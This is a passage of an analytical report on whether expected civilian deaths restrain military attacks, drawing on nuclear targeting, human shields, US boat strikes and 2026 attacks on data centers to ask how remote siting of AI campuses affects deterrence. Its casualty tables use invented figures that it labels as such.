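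Schlesinger and his critics disagreed about how many people a limited Soviet attack would kill, but agreed that the number mattered. If the attack would kill 800,000 people, a president might be able to respond without destroying Soviet cities, and Soviet leaders might believe this too, so limited options seemed worth having. If it would kill 20 million, the victims would see little difference from general war, and neither side could count on a limited reply. The critics feared that an artificially low estimate would make officials more willing to consider nuclear war.

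More accurate missiles reopened this question because they can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion. The energy needed to produce a given blast pressure rises roughly with the cube of the distance from the explosion, so a warhead that misses by half the distance can be about one-eighth as powerful. If it can also destroy the silo from high enough that the fireball does not touch the ground, it produces far less local fallout. Supporters say such weapons make a deterrent threat more believable because a president might really carry it out, and opponents object to them for the same reason.

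Strategists on both sides thought an attack would be easier to contemplate if fewer civilians were expected to die, even when the attacker's own country would be in danger. No government has ever launched such an attack, so their view is untested.

### Civilians placed at a target

A defender who puts human shields at a target raises expected civilian deaths, whereas remote siting lowers them. The target's value and the defenses facing the attacker's aircraft stay the same, so in principle this is the cleanest test available of whether expected civilian deaths restrain attacks. Shields have sometimes worked. In November 2006 the Israeli military warned a militant leader in Gaza that it was about to bomb his house. Neighbors crowded into the building and onto its roof, and Israel called off the strike.

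Bosnia shows how NATO's bombing changed once peacekeepers were less exposed. In May 1995 NATO aircraft bombed ammunition stores held by Bosnian Serb forces, who responded by seizing more than 300 United Nations peacekeepers and chaining some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped bombing. At the end of August, when the hostages were free and other exposed peacekeepers were out of reach, it began a much heavier campaign.

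However, the peacekeepers were soldiers, and many came from Britain, France and other NATO countries, so these governments were protecting their own people. The removal of the hostages made the campaign possible, but NATO also had a stronger motive by August, after the massacre of thousands of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica and a deadly shelling of a Sarajevo market.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq held foreigners at military and industrial sites to deter attacks. It released them in December, a month before the American-led bombing began, so it is unknown whether their presence would have protected those sites.

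Nobody has a reliable figure for how often attackers hold back. Counting how many targets with human shields were bombed and how many were spared would not provide one, because defenders have most reason to put shields at the sites they most expect to lose. Suppose an attacker would bomb 90 percent of a country's command posts and 20 percent of its warehouses if none had shields. If the defender then shields only the command posts, and this cuts the share bombed by a third, to 60 percent, shielded sites are still hit three times as often as unshielded ones. An observer might wrongly conclude that shields make an attack more likely.

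An attacker may also exclude human shields from its estimate of expected civilian deaths. The 2015 US method left out voluntary shields, so the neighbors in Gaza who walked into the house would have added nothing to an American estimate if analysts had classed them as volunteers. An American commander could still have refused to bomb a roof full of people.

### Strikes on boats with no bystanders

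Since September 2, 2025, US forces have attacked small boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the government accuses of carrying drugs. By December 1, 2026, they had killed at least 249 people and destroyed at least 81 vessels (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). The most recent strike by then, on November 30, killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

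JURIST's *UN experts demand an end to unlawful killings by the US* (2026) reported that the Pentagon told Congress its boat strikes aimed to disrupt the drug trade of cartels the government has designated as terrorist organizations. If everyone on board is a legitimate target, a strike on a boat far from shore carries almost no expected civilian deaths, because there are no homes or schools nearby.

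Many lawyers reject that premise. Saul (2026), the UN's independent expert on human rights and counterterrorism, argues in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* that the laws of war do not apply because the cartels are not fighting an armed conflict with the United States. He says these are civilian vessels in peacetime, so US forces may use lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. He considers deaths that might follow months later, when someone in the United States chooses to take the drugs, too remote to qualify. In September 2026 Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026), in *United States*, demanded an end to what they called unlawful killings. Lawfare (2026) summarized an argument by Sarah Harrison that the strikes are murder under American law, and Turse (2025), in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People*, counts the dead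 as civilians.

If these lawyers are right, expected civilian deaths were not low. US forces killed an average of about three people for each vessel they destroyed, and they meant to kill those on board. The campaign would then be a case of deliberate killing, in which the attacker counts the deaths as part of its gain. The government could treat expected civilian deaths as close to zero only because it had decided that nobody on the boats was a civilian.

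The attackers were also almost completely safe, which removed a legal check. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, requires a president to end unauthorized "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves or extends them. Lyngaas's *Justice Department tells Congress Trump doesn’t need its approval for military strikes* reports that, as the deadline approached in the fall of 2025, the head of the department's Office of Legal Counsel told lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. A senior official told reporters that the law applied when American service members were placed "in harm's way", according to the Daily Herald. Barack Obama's administration took a similar position on bombing Libya in 2011, as Reason's *Trump Administration Insists Blowing Up Boats Is Not 'Hostilities'* notes. The Trump administration nevertheless maintains that the United States is in an armed conflict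 with the cartels, as POGO's *Guilt by Association* points out.

This legal argument depends on American forces being safe, so it would have worked just as well if bystanders had been near the boats. It would be much harder to make about a strike on a nuclear-armed rival's data center, because retaliation could endanger American forces within hours.

We therefore can't use the boat strikes to separate the effect of low civilian deaths from that of low risk to the attacker. But they show that a government may choose to kill when it has a less deadly option. According to Saul, the US secretary of state indicated that American forces could have intercepted the boats but chose to destroy them to deter other traffickers. Intercepting them might have won public support, since Walsh and Schulzke's respondents preferred a good alternative even to a drone strike.

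Boats crossed the same empty waters before September 2025, and American forces could already have destroyed them with little danger to themselves. The campaign followed an unpublished order that President Trump reportedly signed in August 2025. In Pakistan, too, armed drones were available for four years before strikes became frequent. In both cases, low risks allowed a government to attack more often once it wanted to, but they did not supply the motive.

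## What the 2026 attacks on data centers show

Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers in 2026, including several in Kyiv and at least one in a small town. These attacks are more like a government's strike on a rival's AI campus would be than attacks on militants, missile silos or boats are. But all three attackers were already at war, and most of the buildings they hit were used for ordinary work such as hosting websites and storing company files.

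### Iran's attacks on Amazon

In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* recounts. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage. The drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused more damage. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had stored only at two of the sites. By then, most customers had used backups or copies to resume work in other regions.

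Amazon's account covers buildings, power and data, so it doesn't show how many people the drones endangered. In July Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026). Amazon permanently lost data in Bahrain, which fits that claim, but the drones in March alone could have caused the loss.

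### Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dates Russia's campaign from mid-September. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026), the institute thinks the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield. One early target was the De Novo data center in Kyiv. In *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, a military expert said the attack would make it harder for Ukraine to process intelligence.

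On September 23 Russia damaged the equipment of two internet providers, and about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had trouble getting online. On September 25 a drone hit a business center in the city's Solomianskyi district and damaged a data center belonging to the telecom company Datagroup. The next day a strike on another office building shut down a data center run by Cosmonova and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Ukraine's prime minister, Serhiy Koretskyi, said Russian attacks damaged about ten data centers in Kyiv in September, according to Hanna Pervak's *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*.

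The attacks continued on October 19, when a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center in Kyiv (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center*, 2026). The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta called the data center the largest in the city. Other targets that night included a logistics hub of Fire Point, which makes drones for Ukraine.

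Even Russia's figures for the campaign are inconsistent. Sputnik's Chinese service, in *俄军周内6次打击乌克兰数据中心* (2026), counted six strikes in the week before October 12, based on Defense Ministry statements. It listed four data centers that the ministry announced on October 6, plus one in Kyiv belonging to the bank Ukrsibbank and one in Odesa called Tenet. But Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) gave a total of five for all of October. With the Datagroup site, the total should be at least seven.

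The ministry justified the attacks by saying that the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". This claim affects whether the sites were lawful targets, but it is hard to check. Ukrainian officials reported no sign of damage to military or state communications, though they would have had good reason to hide any. The founder of MiroHost, a hosting company whose building Russia destroyed, thought the real purpose was to disrupt businesses and spread panic. The ministry gave his view some support on September 27, when it posted a picture of a drone captioned "Digital detox", with the comment "Mandatory!"

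If Russia wanted ordinary people to suffer from the strikes, its campaign is a poor test of whether a government holds back when it regards civilian deaths as a regrettable side effect.

### Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers

Ukraine hit its first Yandex data center on October 8. Yandex is Russia's largest internet company, with businesses that include search, maps, taxis and cloud computing. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), lists the attacks in order:

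| Date | Owner | Place | Approximate population |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex | Sasovo | 25,000 |
| October 9 | Yandex | Kaluga | More than 300,000 |
| October 11 | Yandex | Vladimir | More than 300,000 |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank | Balakovo | Under 200,000 |
| October 18 | VKontakte, a social network | St. Petersburg | More than 5 million |

A city's population is a poor guide to who was near the building. The Kaluga site, for example, was in an industrial park. Fire Point, which made the drones, said they had disabled several modules there and that the site was Yandex's largest, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The company had a commercial interest in describing the attack as a success. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Sberbank site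 as still under construction, so the people most at risk there may have been builders rather than technicians.

The strikes disrupted banking, ride-hailing, online shopping and navigation across Russia, and some courts reportedly postponed hearings. The sites hit in October held about 11 percent of the country's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services were running again by November 11, but full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex said it had restored about 97 percent of the affected cloud customers' data and had permanently lost the rest.

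Yandex kept copies of customers' cloud files at several data centers and had rehearsed losing one of its six sites, but Ukraine hit three in four days. A state that wanted to stop an AI project that had backup sites might also have to attack several places. If planners expected 4 deaths at each of three remote sites, they would expect 12 in total.

### Solomianskyi and Sasovo

The September 25 attack in Kyiv and the October 8 attack in Sasovo had very different results. TechSpot's account of the first and Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) give these details:

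| | Datagroup, Kyiv | Yandex, Sasovo |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | Business center in a crowded district of the capital | Grounds of a machine-tool plant in a small town |
| Killed | 4 | 0 |
| Injured | 7, including a child | 0 |
| Service | Continued from backup sites | Stopped completely |
| AI hardware | None reported | Two supercomputers, condition unknown on the day |
| Official reason | The site handled military intelligence | No official comment that day |

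None of Datagroup's employees was hurt in Kyiv. Rescuers found three of the four dead in a parking lot outside the building. As far as anyone has reported, the victims were near the data center by chance or used the same building for something else. Building data centers in remote places would keep such people out of danger.

Location does not fully explain the difference in deaths. Ukraine attacked Sasovo overnight, when a factory yard would probably be emptier than during a day shift. TechSpot does not give the time of the Kyiv attack. Luck also matters when the numbers are this small, and the death toll in Kyiv might have been one if those three people had parked somewhere else.

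It is also unclear whether Ukraine picked Sasovo because few people would die there. Meduza could not tell whether Ukraine was aiming at the data center or at the Sasta plant, which supplies defense companies and is under Western sanctions. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir over the next three days make the data center the more likely target. But if Ukraine was trying to damage Yandex, it had reason to choose Sasovo whatever the risk to civilians, because two of the company's three supercomputers were there.

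The strike in Sasovo harmed nobody and did far more damage to services than the one in Kyiv, which made Sasovo a good target for an attacker. Critics of remote siting worry about this combination. A single case can't show how often it will occur, but it does show that a data center in a small town can be valuable enough to attack.

### Whether the attackers spared cities

Russia attacked data centers even though they were in cities. It repeatedly hit office buildings in Kyiv, struck De Novo again less than two weeks after the first attack, and destroyed another data center on Predslavynska Street, pictured in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Photos show aftermath after Russia destroys another data center in Kyiv* (2026). On October 6, Russia's Defense Ministry itself announced that it had hit four data centers "in major Ukrainian cities", as Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian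 Cities* (2026) put it. Ukraine also attacked a data center in St. Petersburg, Russia's second-largest city.

A list of successful attacks can't show how many sites the attackers considered and spared. If nearly all of a country's data centers are in cities, even a fairly careful attacker will hit mostly urban ones. A better test would compare the share of urban data centers hit with the share of rural ones hit, after allowing for their value and air defenses, but nobody has published those figures.

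The war also makes it harder to tell how much weight the attackers gave to civilian deaths. Russia and Ukraine were already bombing each other, so one more strike may have brought little extra retaliation. If the attacker in the invented data center example expected no extra retaliation, it would spare the site beside the town out of concern for civilians only if destroying the site were worth between 10 and 30 units, instead of 100.

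The expected death tolls may have been too low to restrain anyone. The Associated Press explains that a drone with a relatively light load of explosives can do lasting damage to a data center, because the building is full of servers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A small warhead also endangers fewer people nearby than a large one. The September attacks on Kyiv damaged about ten data centers and reportedly killed four people, or five if a fatal strike near a Ukrtelecom office was meant for the telecom company. That would be about half a death per damaged site.

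That count probably omits some deaths. For example, when a drone hit an office building in Dnipro on September 28, the regional administration reported casualties without naming the companies inside. Even if the true average were several times higher, it would be far below the 40 deaths in the invented example. Russia's willingness to attack these buildings is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if planners forecast dozens of deaths.

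### Whether they chose quieter hours

An attacker who wants to destroy an office building without killing the people who work there can wait until night. This table lists the strikes on or near data centers for which reports give a time of day or a casualty figure. A dash marks a missing time or figure.

| Date | Target | Time | Reported casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 18 | De Novo, Kyiv | Night | – |
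| September 25 | Datagroup, Kyiv | – | 4 killed, 7 injured |
| September 27 | Unnamed data center, Kyiv | Morning | 3 injured |
| September 28 | Academy of Sciences, near a Ukrtelecom office, Kyiv | Day | 1 killed, 3 injured |
| September 30 | De Novo, Kyiv | Night | – |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Night | None |
| October 10 | Tenet, Odesa | Night | – |
| October 19 | Datagroup, Kyiv | Night | No employees hurt |

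Both attacks known to have happened in daytime hurt people. On September 27, Russia hit the same data center twice in one morning, and the first strike injured two children and another person, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia strikes facility twice, injuring 3 including 2 children* (2026). The next day, people trapped in the burning Academy of Sciences building tried to climb out of the windows. No deaths have been reported from the night attacks, but three of them have no casualty report at all.

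The night attacks are weak evidence of concern for civilians. Russia was striking Kyiv almost around the clock by early October, according to Meduza, so some of its strikes would have come at night anyway. Darkness also helps drones get past defenders who rely on sight. Attacking at night does not protect people in the apartments next door.

Most of the casualty figures come from the side under attack. Kyiv's mayor reported the deaths on September 25 and 28, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy reported the injured children, and Datagroup spoke only for its own employees. A government under attack may emphasize civilian deaths to win sympathy, while a company may play down the damage to reassure customers. The Associated Press found Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte "coy about the damage". The figures may still be accurate, but there is no neutral count to check them against.

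### What officials said about the dead

In the statements these outlets quote, no official on either side mentions a forecast of civilian deaths to defend an attack or to explain why the military had held one back. Russia's Defense Ministry justified its strikes by saying the data centers served the Ukrainian army. When the ministry announced the second attack on De Novo, it called the site one of the main points for exchanging internet traffic in the interests of Ukraine's forces, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026).

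Ukraine made no official comment on the day of its attack on Sasovo, although it could have pointed out that the attack had hurt nobody. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* quotes Andriy Kovalenko, a former official who had led Ukraine's work against disinformation, who wrote only "Two can play that game". Zelenskyy later suggested that the strikes on Yandex had reduced bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

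A government that expected voters or allies to punish it for civilian deaths would have good reason to publicize a strike that caused none. Neither government seems to have thought this worth doing, which suggests that they did not expect deaths at data centers to affect their support much. Either may still have estimated the deaths, since armed forces rarely publish such estimates, and Ukrainian planners may have chosen their targets with great care.

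### How people reacted when nobody died

The attack on Sasovo is the clearest test of whether a strike that kills nobody provokes a weaker reaction. Yandex's shares fell by more than 3 percent that day. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad* that Russian companies began to look for backup data centers in Kazakhstan and Belarus after the October strikes. The attack affected people and businesses across the country, so it was not easy to ignore even without victims.

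Russia kept attacking Ukrainian data centers, hitting two on October 10 and destroying the Datagroup site on October 19, the day after Ukraine struck St. Petersburg. These attacks may have been reprisals, but Russia had begun its campaign three weeks before the attack on Sasovo and might have continued it anyway. The dates alone therefore can't show that a bloodless strike led to retaliation.

There is better evidence that Ukraine was retaliating against Russia. Ukraine first hit a Yandex site about three weeks after Russia's early strike on De Novo, and both Meduza and the Council on Foreign Relations treat the Yandex attacks as a response to Russia's. Kovalenko's remark also suggests that Ukraine was responding to attacks on its data centers by attacking Russian ones, rather than taking revenge for particular deaths. Under MAIM, a state that disabled a rival's AI campus without killing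 anyone might still risk an attack on its own.

Allies can also object to attacks for reasons other than deaths. President Trump has blamed higher oil prices on Ukraine's drone strikes against Russian oil refineries. If customers in other countries relied on a remote data center, an attack on it could draw similar complaints even if nobody died.

### AI hardware and the threat to Stargate

Few of the sites were built for AI. The clearest exceptions were Sasovo, which housed the Yandex supercomputers Lyapunov and Chervonenkis, and Vladimir, which housed the third, Galushkin. Yandex used them to train neural networks. Sanctions make their American-designed Nvidia A100 chips hard for Russia to replace. The Associated Press also describes the Sberbank site in Balakovo as an AI hub.

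Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian group that campaigns for internet freedom, said the damage "sets Russia far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that the damage will set Russia back but expects little effect on the global race. According to a university close to the Kremlin, Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The Chervonenkis supercomputer ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and had since dropped out of the top hundred.

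Ukraine was damaging a company that much of Russia uses every day. It was not trying to stop a rival that was about to dominate it through AI, so its choices are a poor guide to what a government would do if it feared a decisive breakthrough.

Iran's threats against Stargate UAE are closer to the situation MAIM describes. Stargate is an AI campus in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and Nvidia. Its planners first imagined it covering ten square miles. After Iran attacked the Amazon sites and threatened Stargate, the project was reportedly under review. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers in the Gulf and their undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The cost of insuring property in the region has risen, and the Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle or Google can promise customers that attacks will not happen again.

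A threat to expensive data centers may affect where companies build them, even if an attack would kill few people. But Iran linked its October warning to a renewed war, not to how powerful the AI in the data centers became. The warning therefore gives developers a reason to build elsewhere, but not to slow down their work on AI.

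## Who would be at risk at a remote AI campus, and what restraint is left

The data centers attacked in 2026 were small compared with the campuses that companies are building in the United States. Yandex's largest site has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, while Meta plans 5,000 megawatts at Hyperion, its campus in rural Louisiana. A remote campus of that size has few neighbors, but thousands of people may work there, and many of them sleep nearby during the years of construction.

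### Operating staff and builders

Hyperion will have about 1,000 permanent jobs, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. The campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site in OpenAI's Stargate program, will have about 300, according to Construction Owners' *Stargate AI data center nears completion in Abilene*. But Pitcock (2026), an executive at Oracle, which operates the Abilene data center, says in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that an AI data center typically has more than a thousand. He was trying to persuade communities that data centers bring work, so he had a reason to give a high figure.

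These are totals, and employees do not all work at the same time. Suppose half of them work office hours on weekdays and the other half rotate through four crews, with one crew always on duty. A campus with 1,000 employees would then have 625 people at work during weekday office hours and 125 at night. A campus with 300 employees would have about 190 during office hours and 40 at night.

Builders far outnumber operators during construction. Souders (2026) reports in *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* that Abilene has had up to 9,000 workers on site. Goldman (2026) reported in *Meta’s $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos in small town* that Hyperion had about 3,700 in March 2026, some of them working 12-hour shifts, and that heavy machinery ran around the clock. Meta has since enlarged the project and expects a peak of 7,500 workers.

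Construction can also continue long after the first machines start running. KPEL, a Louisiana radio station, reports that Meta expects Hyperion to be fully operational by 2036. Converge Digest's *Crusoe plans 900 MW campus in Abilene to support Microsoft workloads* reports that the developer Crusoe plans to open the first building of an expansion there in mid-2027, when the earlier phases should already be running. A campus may therefore have both operators and builders on site for much of its life.

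Rural areas rarely have enough spare homes for so many workers, so contractors build housing for them. One of Hyperion's main contractors hired a company to build a 130-acre complex with more than 300 RV sites. Goldman also visited a dead-end road with eight houses where developers were adding two parks for up to 700 more RVs. In Texas, the housing company Target Hospitality expects to house up to 1,500 workers near a data center in Dickens County, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Housing Expands Across Texas*, and about 4,000 people at another campus, according to Mann Publications' *Newswire Hospitality*. A developer who chooses an empty place can therefore create a small town beside the campus, at least for a few years.

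### A campus on farmland and one beside a city

Hyperion stands on former farmland at Holly Ridge, about 15 minutes by road from the small town of Rayville and 30 from the city of Monroe. The campus will eventually cover more than 3,200 acres, according to WRKF's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026). Only about 20,000 people live in Richland Parish, but some are close to the site. News From The States reports that truck noise outside Holly Ridge Elementary School disrupts lessons.

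Colossus 2, where Elon Musk's SpaceXAI trains its Grok chatbot, is in the Whitehaven neighborhood of Memphis, Tennessee. Its main power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes houses across the road from the plant and reports that residents counted at least ten schools, three daycares and 27 churches within two miles.

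*Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide around the plant's gas turbines. About 116,000 people, including 30,100 children, live where the pollutant rose markedly. Most of them live too far from the campus to be hurt by an explosion there, but the figure gives an idea of how many people could be downwind of a fire.

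NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5 percent of 4,283 existing American data centers are in metropolitan or smaller urban areas. Those areas officially include whole counties, so some of the "urban" sites may be surrounded by fields. Pew Research Center's *Most new data centers in the US are coming to rural areas* (2026) finds that most new data centers are planned for rural areas, although 38 percent of Americans already live within five miles of an operating one.

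EDGI's *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution* counts about 4 million people within a mile of 550 data centers, an average of roughly 7,300 per center. Most are ordinary data centers rather than AI campuses, but the average is a useful check on the numbers below.

### Expected deaths at two invented sites

This comparison uses invented numbers and describes no real site, weapon or plan. Two identical campuses employ 1,000 people each, one in a city and one on farmland. Each campus is either finished or partly built, meaning that some halls are running while builders work on others.

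| Group | Present by day | Present at night | Average chance of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating staff, both sites | 625 | 125 | 4% |
| Builders, both sites, if partly built | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Close neighbors, city | 3,000 | 5,000 | 1% |
| Close neighbors, remote site | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| People in worker housing, remote site, if partly built | 300 | 2,000 | 1% |

Construction workers in the city commute from homes all over the area, so only the remote site needs worker housing, which in this example is right beside the campus. A warning from the attacker gets four out of five people in every group out of danger. Without a warning, expected deaths at the finished city site by day are 625 × 0.04 + 3,000 × 0.01, or 55.

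| Stage and hour | City, no warning | City, with warning | Remote, no warning | Remote, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, day | 55 | 11 | 26 | 5 |
| Finished, night | 55 | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Partly built, day | 105 | 21 | 79 | 16 |
| Partly built, night | 65 | 13 | 36 | 7 |

Moving the campus to farmland reduces expected deaths most once the builders have left. Without a warning, the reduction at the finished site is about half during the day and almost nine-tenths at night. At the partly built site, the daytime reduction is only a quarter, because most of the people in danger are workers who would be on the campus wherever it was.

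The time of an attack doesn't change the expected deaths at the finished city site, because more neighbors are at home when fewer staff are at work. At the finished remote site, attacking at night reduces expected deaths from 26 to 6. Night makes less difference during construction because workers live nearby. Their housing accounts for 20 of the 36 deaths expected at night, and putting it several miles away would reduce the total to 16.

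The remote totals also depend heavily on how many people run the campus. If the finished remote site had 300 employees instead of 1,000, expected deaths would be between 8 and 9 by day and between 2 and 3 at night.

The laws of war require an effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit one. A warning would probably work less well than assumed in the table. Families asleep in a city may be slow to leave. At Hyperion, vehicle crashes on the roads to the site have risen by more than 600 percent since construction began, so several thousand workers might not get away quickly. An attacker also may not want to give a warning. The chips could not be moved in an hour, but engineers might copy a nearly finished model to another site, and the owner's government could prepare to retaliate.

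An official estimate might also leave out some of the people in the table. Civilians lose their legal protection while they directly participate in hostilities, and *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), leaves open whether operating a dual-use data center could count. If an attacker decided that it did, the estimate for the finished remote site would fall to 1 at any hour, while the estimate for the city would still be 30 by day and 50 at night. A remote campus thus gets nearly all its protection from people whose civilian status an attacker has a reason to dispute, much as the United States disputes the status of the people on the boats it has destroyed.

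### How the totals compare with past limits

The old American thresholds counted injured civilians as well as deaths. In Iraq in 2003, the threshold for sending an attack to the defense secretary was 30 expected casualties. If only deaths were counted, an unwarned attack on the finished city site would have gone to the secretary, but one on the finished remote site would not. In Ukraine in October 2026, the UN recorded more than five injured civilians for each one killed. At that ratio, even the table's lowest estimate for an unwarned attack, 6 deaths, would mean about 38 casualties, which is above the threshold. The ratio varies with the weapon and the place, but a commander who compared expected deaths with a casualty threshold would make the attack look much easier to approve than it was.

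Past decisions do not establish a casualty threshold either. In 2003 British officials approved the attack on Ali Hassan al-Majid, which was estimated to cause 51 casualties if carried out at night. In 1999 the White House decided against attacking Tarnak Farms, where the estimate was 60 to 65. The targets mattered more than the small difference between the estimates.

The risks of death assumed in this comparison are invented, and they may be far too high for the kind of attack that states have actually carried out. According to an incomplete public count, attacks on data centers in Kyiv in September 2026 killed about one person for every two damaged sites. If every assumed risk were a tenth as large, an unwarned night attack would be expected to kill between 5 and 6 people at the finished city site and fewer than 1 at the remote one. Moving the campus would still prevent most of the expected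 deaths, but that would be fewer than six people.

### Fuel, smoke and power plants

The totals cover people hurt at or beside the campus during the attack. They leave out harm from fires and damaged power plants, which could endanger people much farther away.

Many AI campuses will have their own generators because the public grid cannot supply them soon enough. In the first half of 2026, American developers nearly doubled their planned gas-fired capacity for directly powering data centers, to 189 gigawatts, according to Qiang and colleagues. Crusoe's expansion in Abilene includes a 900-megawatt plant and batteries. If a plant is some distance from the computers it serves, the people around it need a separate count. At Colossus 2, a count around the data center alone would miss the families near the plant in Southaven.

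A nuclear reactor beside a campus could make the consequences of an attack much worse, because radioactive material could spread far beyond the farmland. Additional Protocol I gives nuclear power stations special protection for this reason, so the reactor might restrain an attacker more than the campus itself would. But a campus can use nuclear power without having a reactor nearby. Meta's agreement with the utility Entergy will pay for seven gas plants and three large batteries, and possibly for more nuclear power, including an increase in the output of Waterford 3, an existing reactor elsewhere in Louisiana. An attack on Hyperion's buildings would not damage that reactor.

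Fire is a more ordinary danger. LA School Report's *Nearly 1,900 U.S. Public Schools Within a Mile of a Data Center* notes that many data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts. The stored fuel can burn. A safety supplier quoted by BeBeez says that lithium batteries can overheat, explode or leak chemicals, and that firefighters need large amounts of water to control them. The supplier sells protection against such fires, but they do happen, and one in 2022 shut down South Korea's main messaging service.

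Nobody has a good estimate of how smoke from an attacked data center would affect people's health. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), by CEOBS, which studies the environmental effects of war, argues that coverage of these attacks has focused on lost services and neglected pollution. It cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by October 17, 2026, so there should be evidence to collect.

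Distance from a city protects people less from drifting pollution than from an explosion. Qiang and colleagues found that the rise in nitrogen dioxide from the turbines in Southaven fell by half within about four kilometers. But nitrogen oxides also form fine particles as they drift, and the researchers estimate that these particles cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, only half of them within 150 kilometers. Using a more recent estimate of how dangerous the particles are would nearly double the number of deaths. These estimates are for a year of normal operation, whereas a fire lasting a few days would release different substances in different amounts.

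Damage to a power plant can also cut off electricity to people unconnected to the campus. The danger is greater when the plant feeds the public grid, as a utility's plants normally do, than when it supplies only the computers. Suddenly losing a very large customer can also disturb the grid, because generators then produce more power than is being used.

### Knock-on deaths and sites used only for training

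Moffet and Travers warn in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that commercial data centers may run software for water supplies, electricity and transport, and may hold hospitals' patient records. A fire at one data center in Strasbourg in 2021 took 3.6 million web pages offline. But the number of services lost is a poor guide to the number of deaths, because a web page is easier to do without than an ambulance dispatch system, and a careful hospital keeps copies of its data elsewhere.

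Suppose, again with invented figures, that a campus runs emergency dispatch for a region with 2,000 calls a day. An attack stops the system for three days, and the delays kill 2 in every 1,000 callers. That adds 12 deaths wherever the campus is located. The total for an unwarned attack at night on the finished remote site rises from 6 to 18, and in the city it rises from 55 to 67. Counting these deaths reduces the city attack from about nine times as deadly as the remote one to less than four times. Remote siting does not prevent the added deaths, so it also leaves intact whatever restraint they provide.

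An attack on a site used only for training would cause far fewer civilian casualties from interrupted services. Training is a long calculation that produces a model, and nobody outside the company depends on it from hour to hour. Engineers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, so after an interruption they would lose time and perhaps some recent work. Customers may later build the finished model into services that cannot stop safely, but those services can run at other data centers.

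Few large sites are likely to keep being used only for training. Louisiana's development agency describes Hyperion as home to Meta's largest training cluster, but the same chips could answer users' questions. SpaceXAI trains Grok at Colossus 2 and sells computing power there to Anthropic, a rival AI company. The Pentagon's chief AI officer told a court that Grok was one of four leading commercial models able to support national security work. An attacker could not easily tell from outside which customers would lose service if such a site were struck.

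The site that most worries a rival under MAIM would be training a dangerously powerful model, and if it did nothing else, few hospitals or emergency services would fail when it stopped. The prospect of knock-on deaths could therefore do the least to deter an attack on the most tempting target. The site's owner could strengthen this deterrent by running hospital software on the same machines, but that would endanger patients to protect chips. Moffet and Travers worry about civilians becoming a "digital shield" in this way, and argue that states should physically separate civilian data centers from military ones. Separation would protect patients from attacks on military computers, but, like remote siting, it would also weaken a restraint on those attacks.

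### Restraints that do not depend on location

The threat of retaliation is the most important restraint left at a remote site. A missile fired into Louisiana would be an attack on the United States even if it landed in an empty field. In their Modern War Institute article, Vogt and Kollars argue that being inside a large country's borders protects a data center from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

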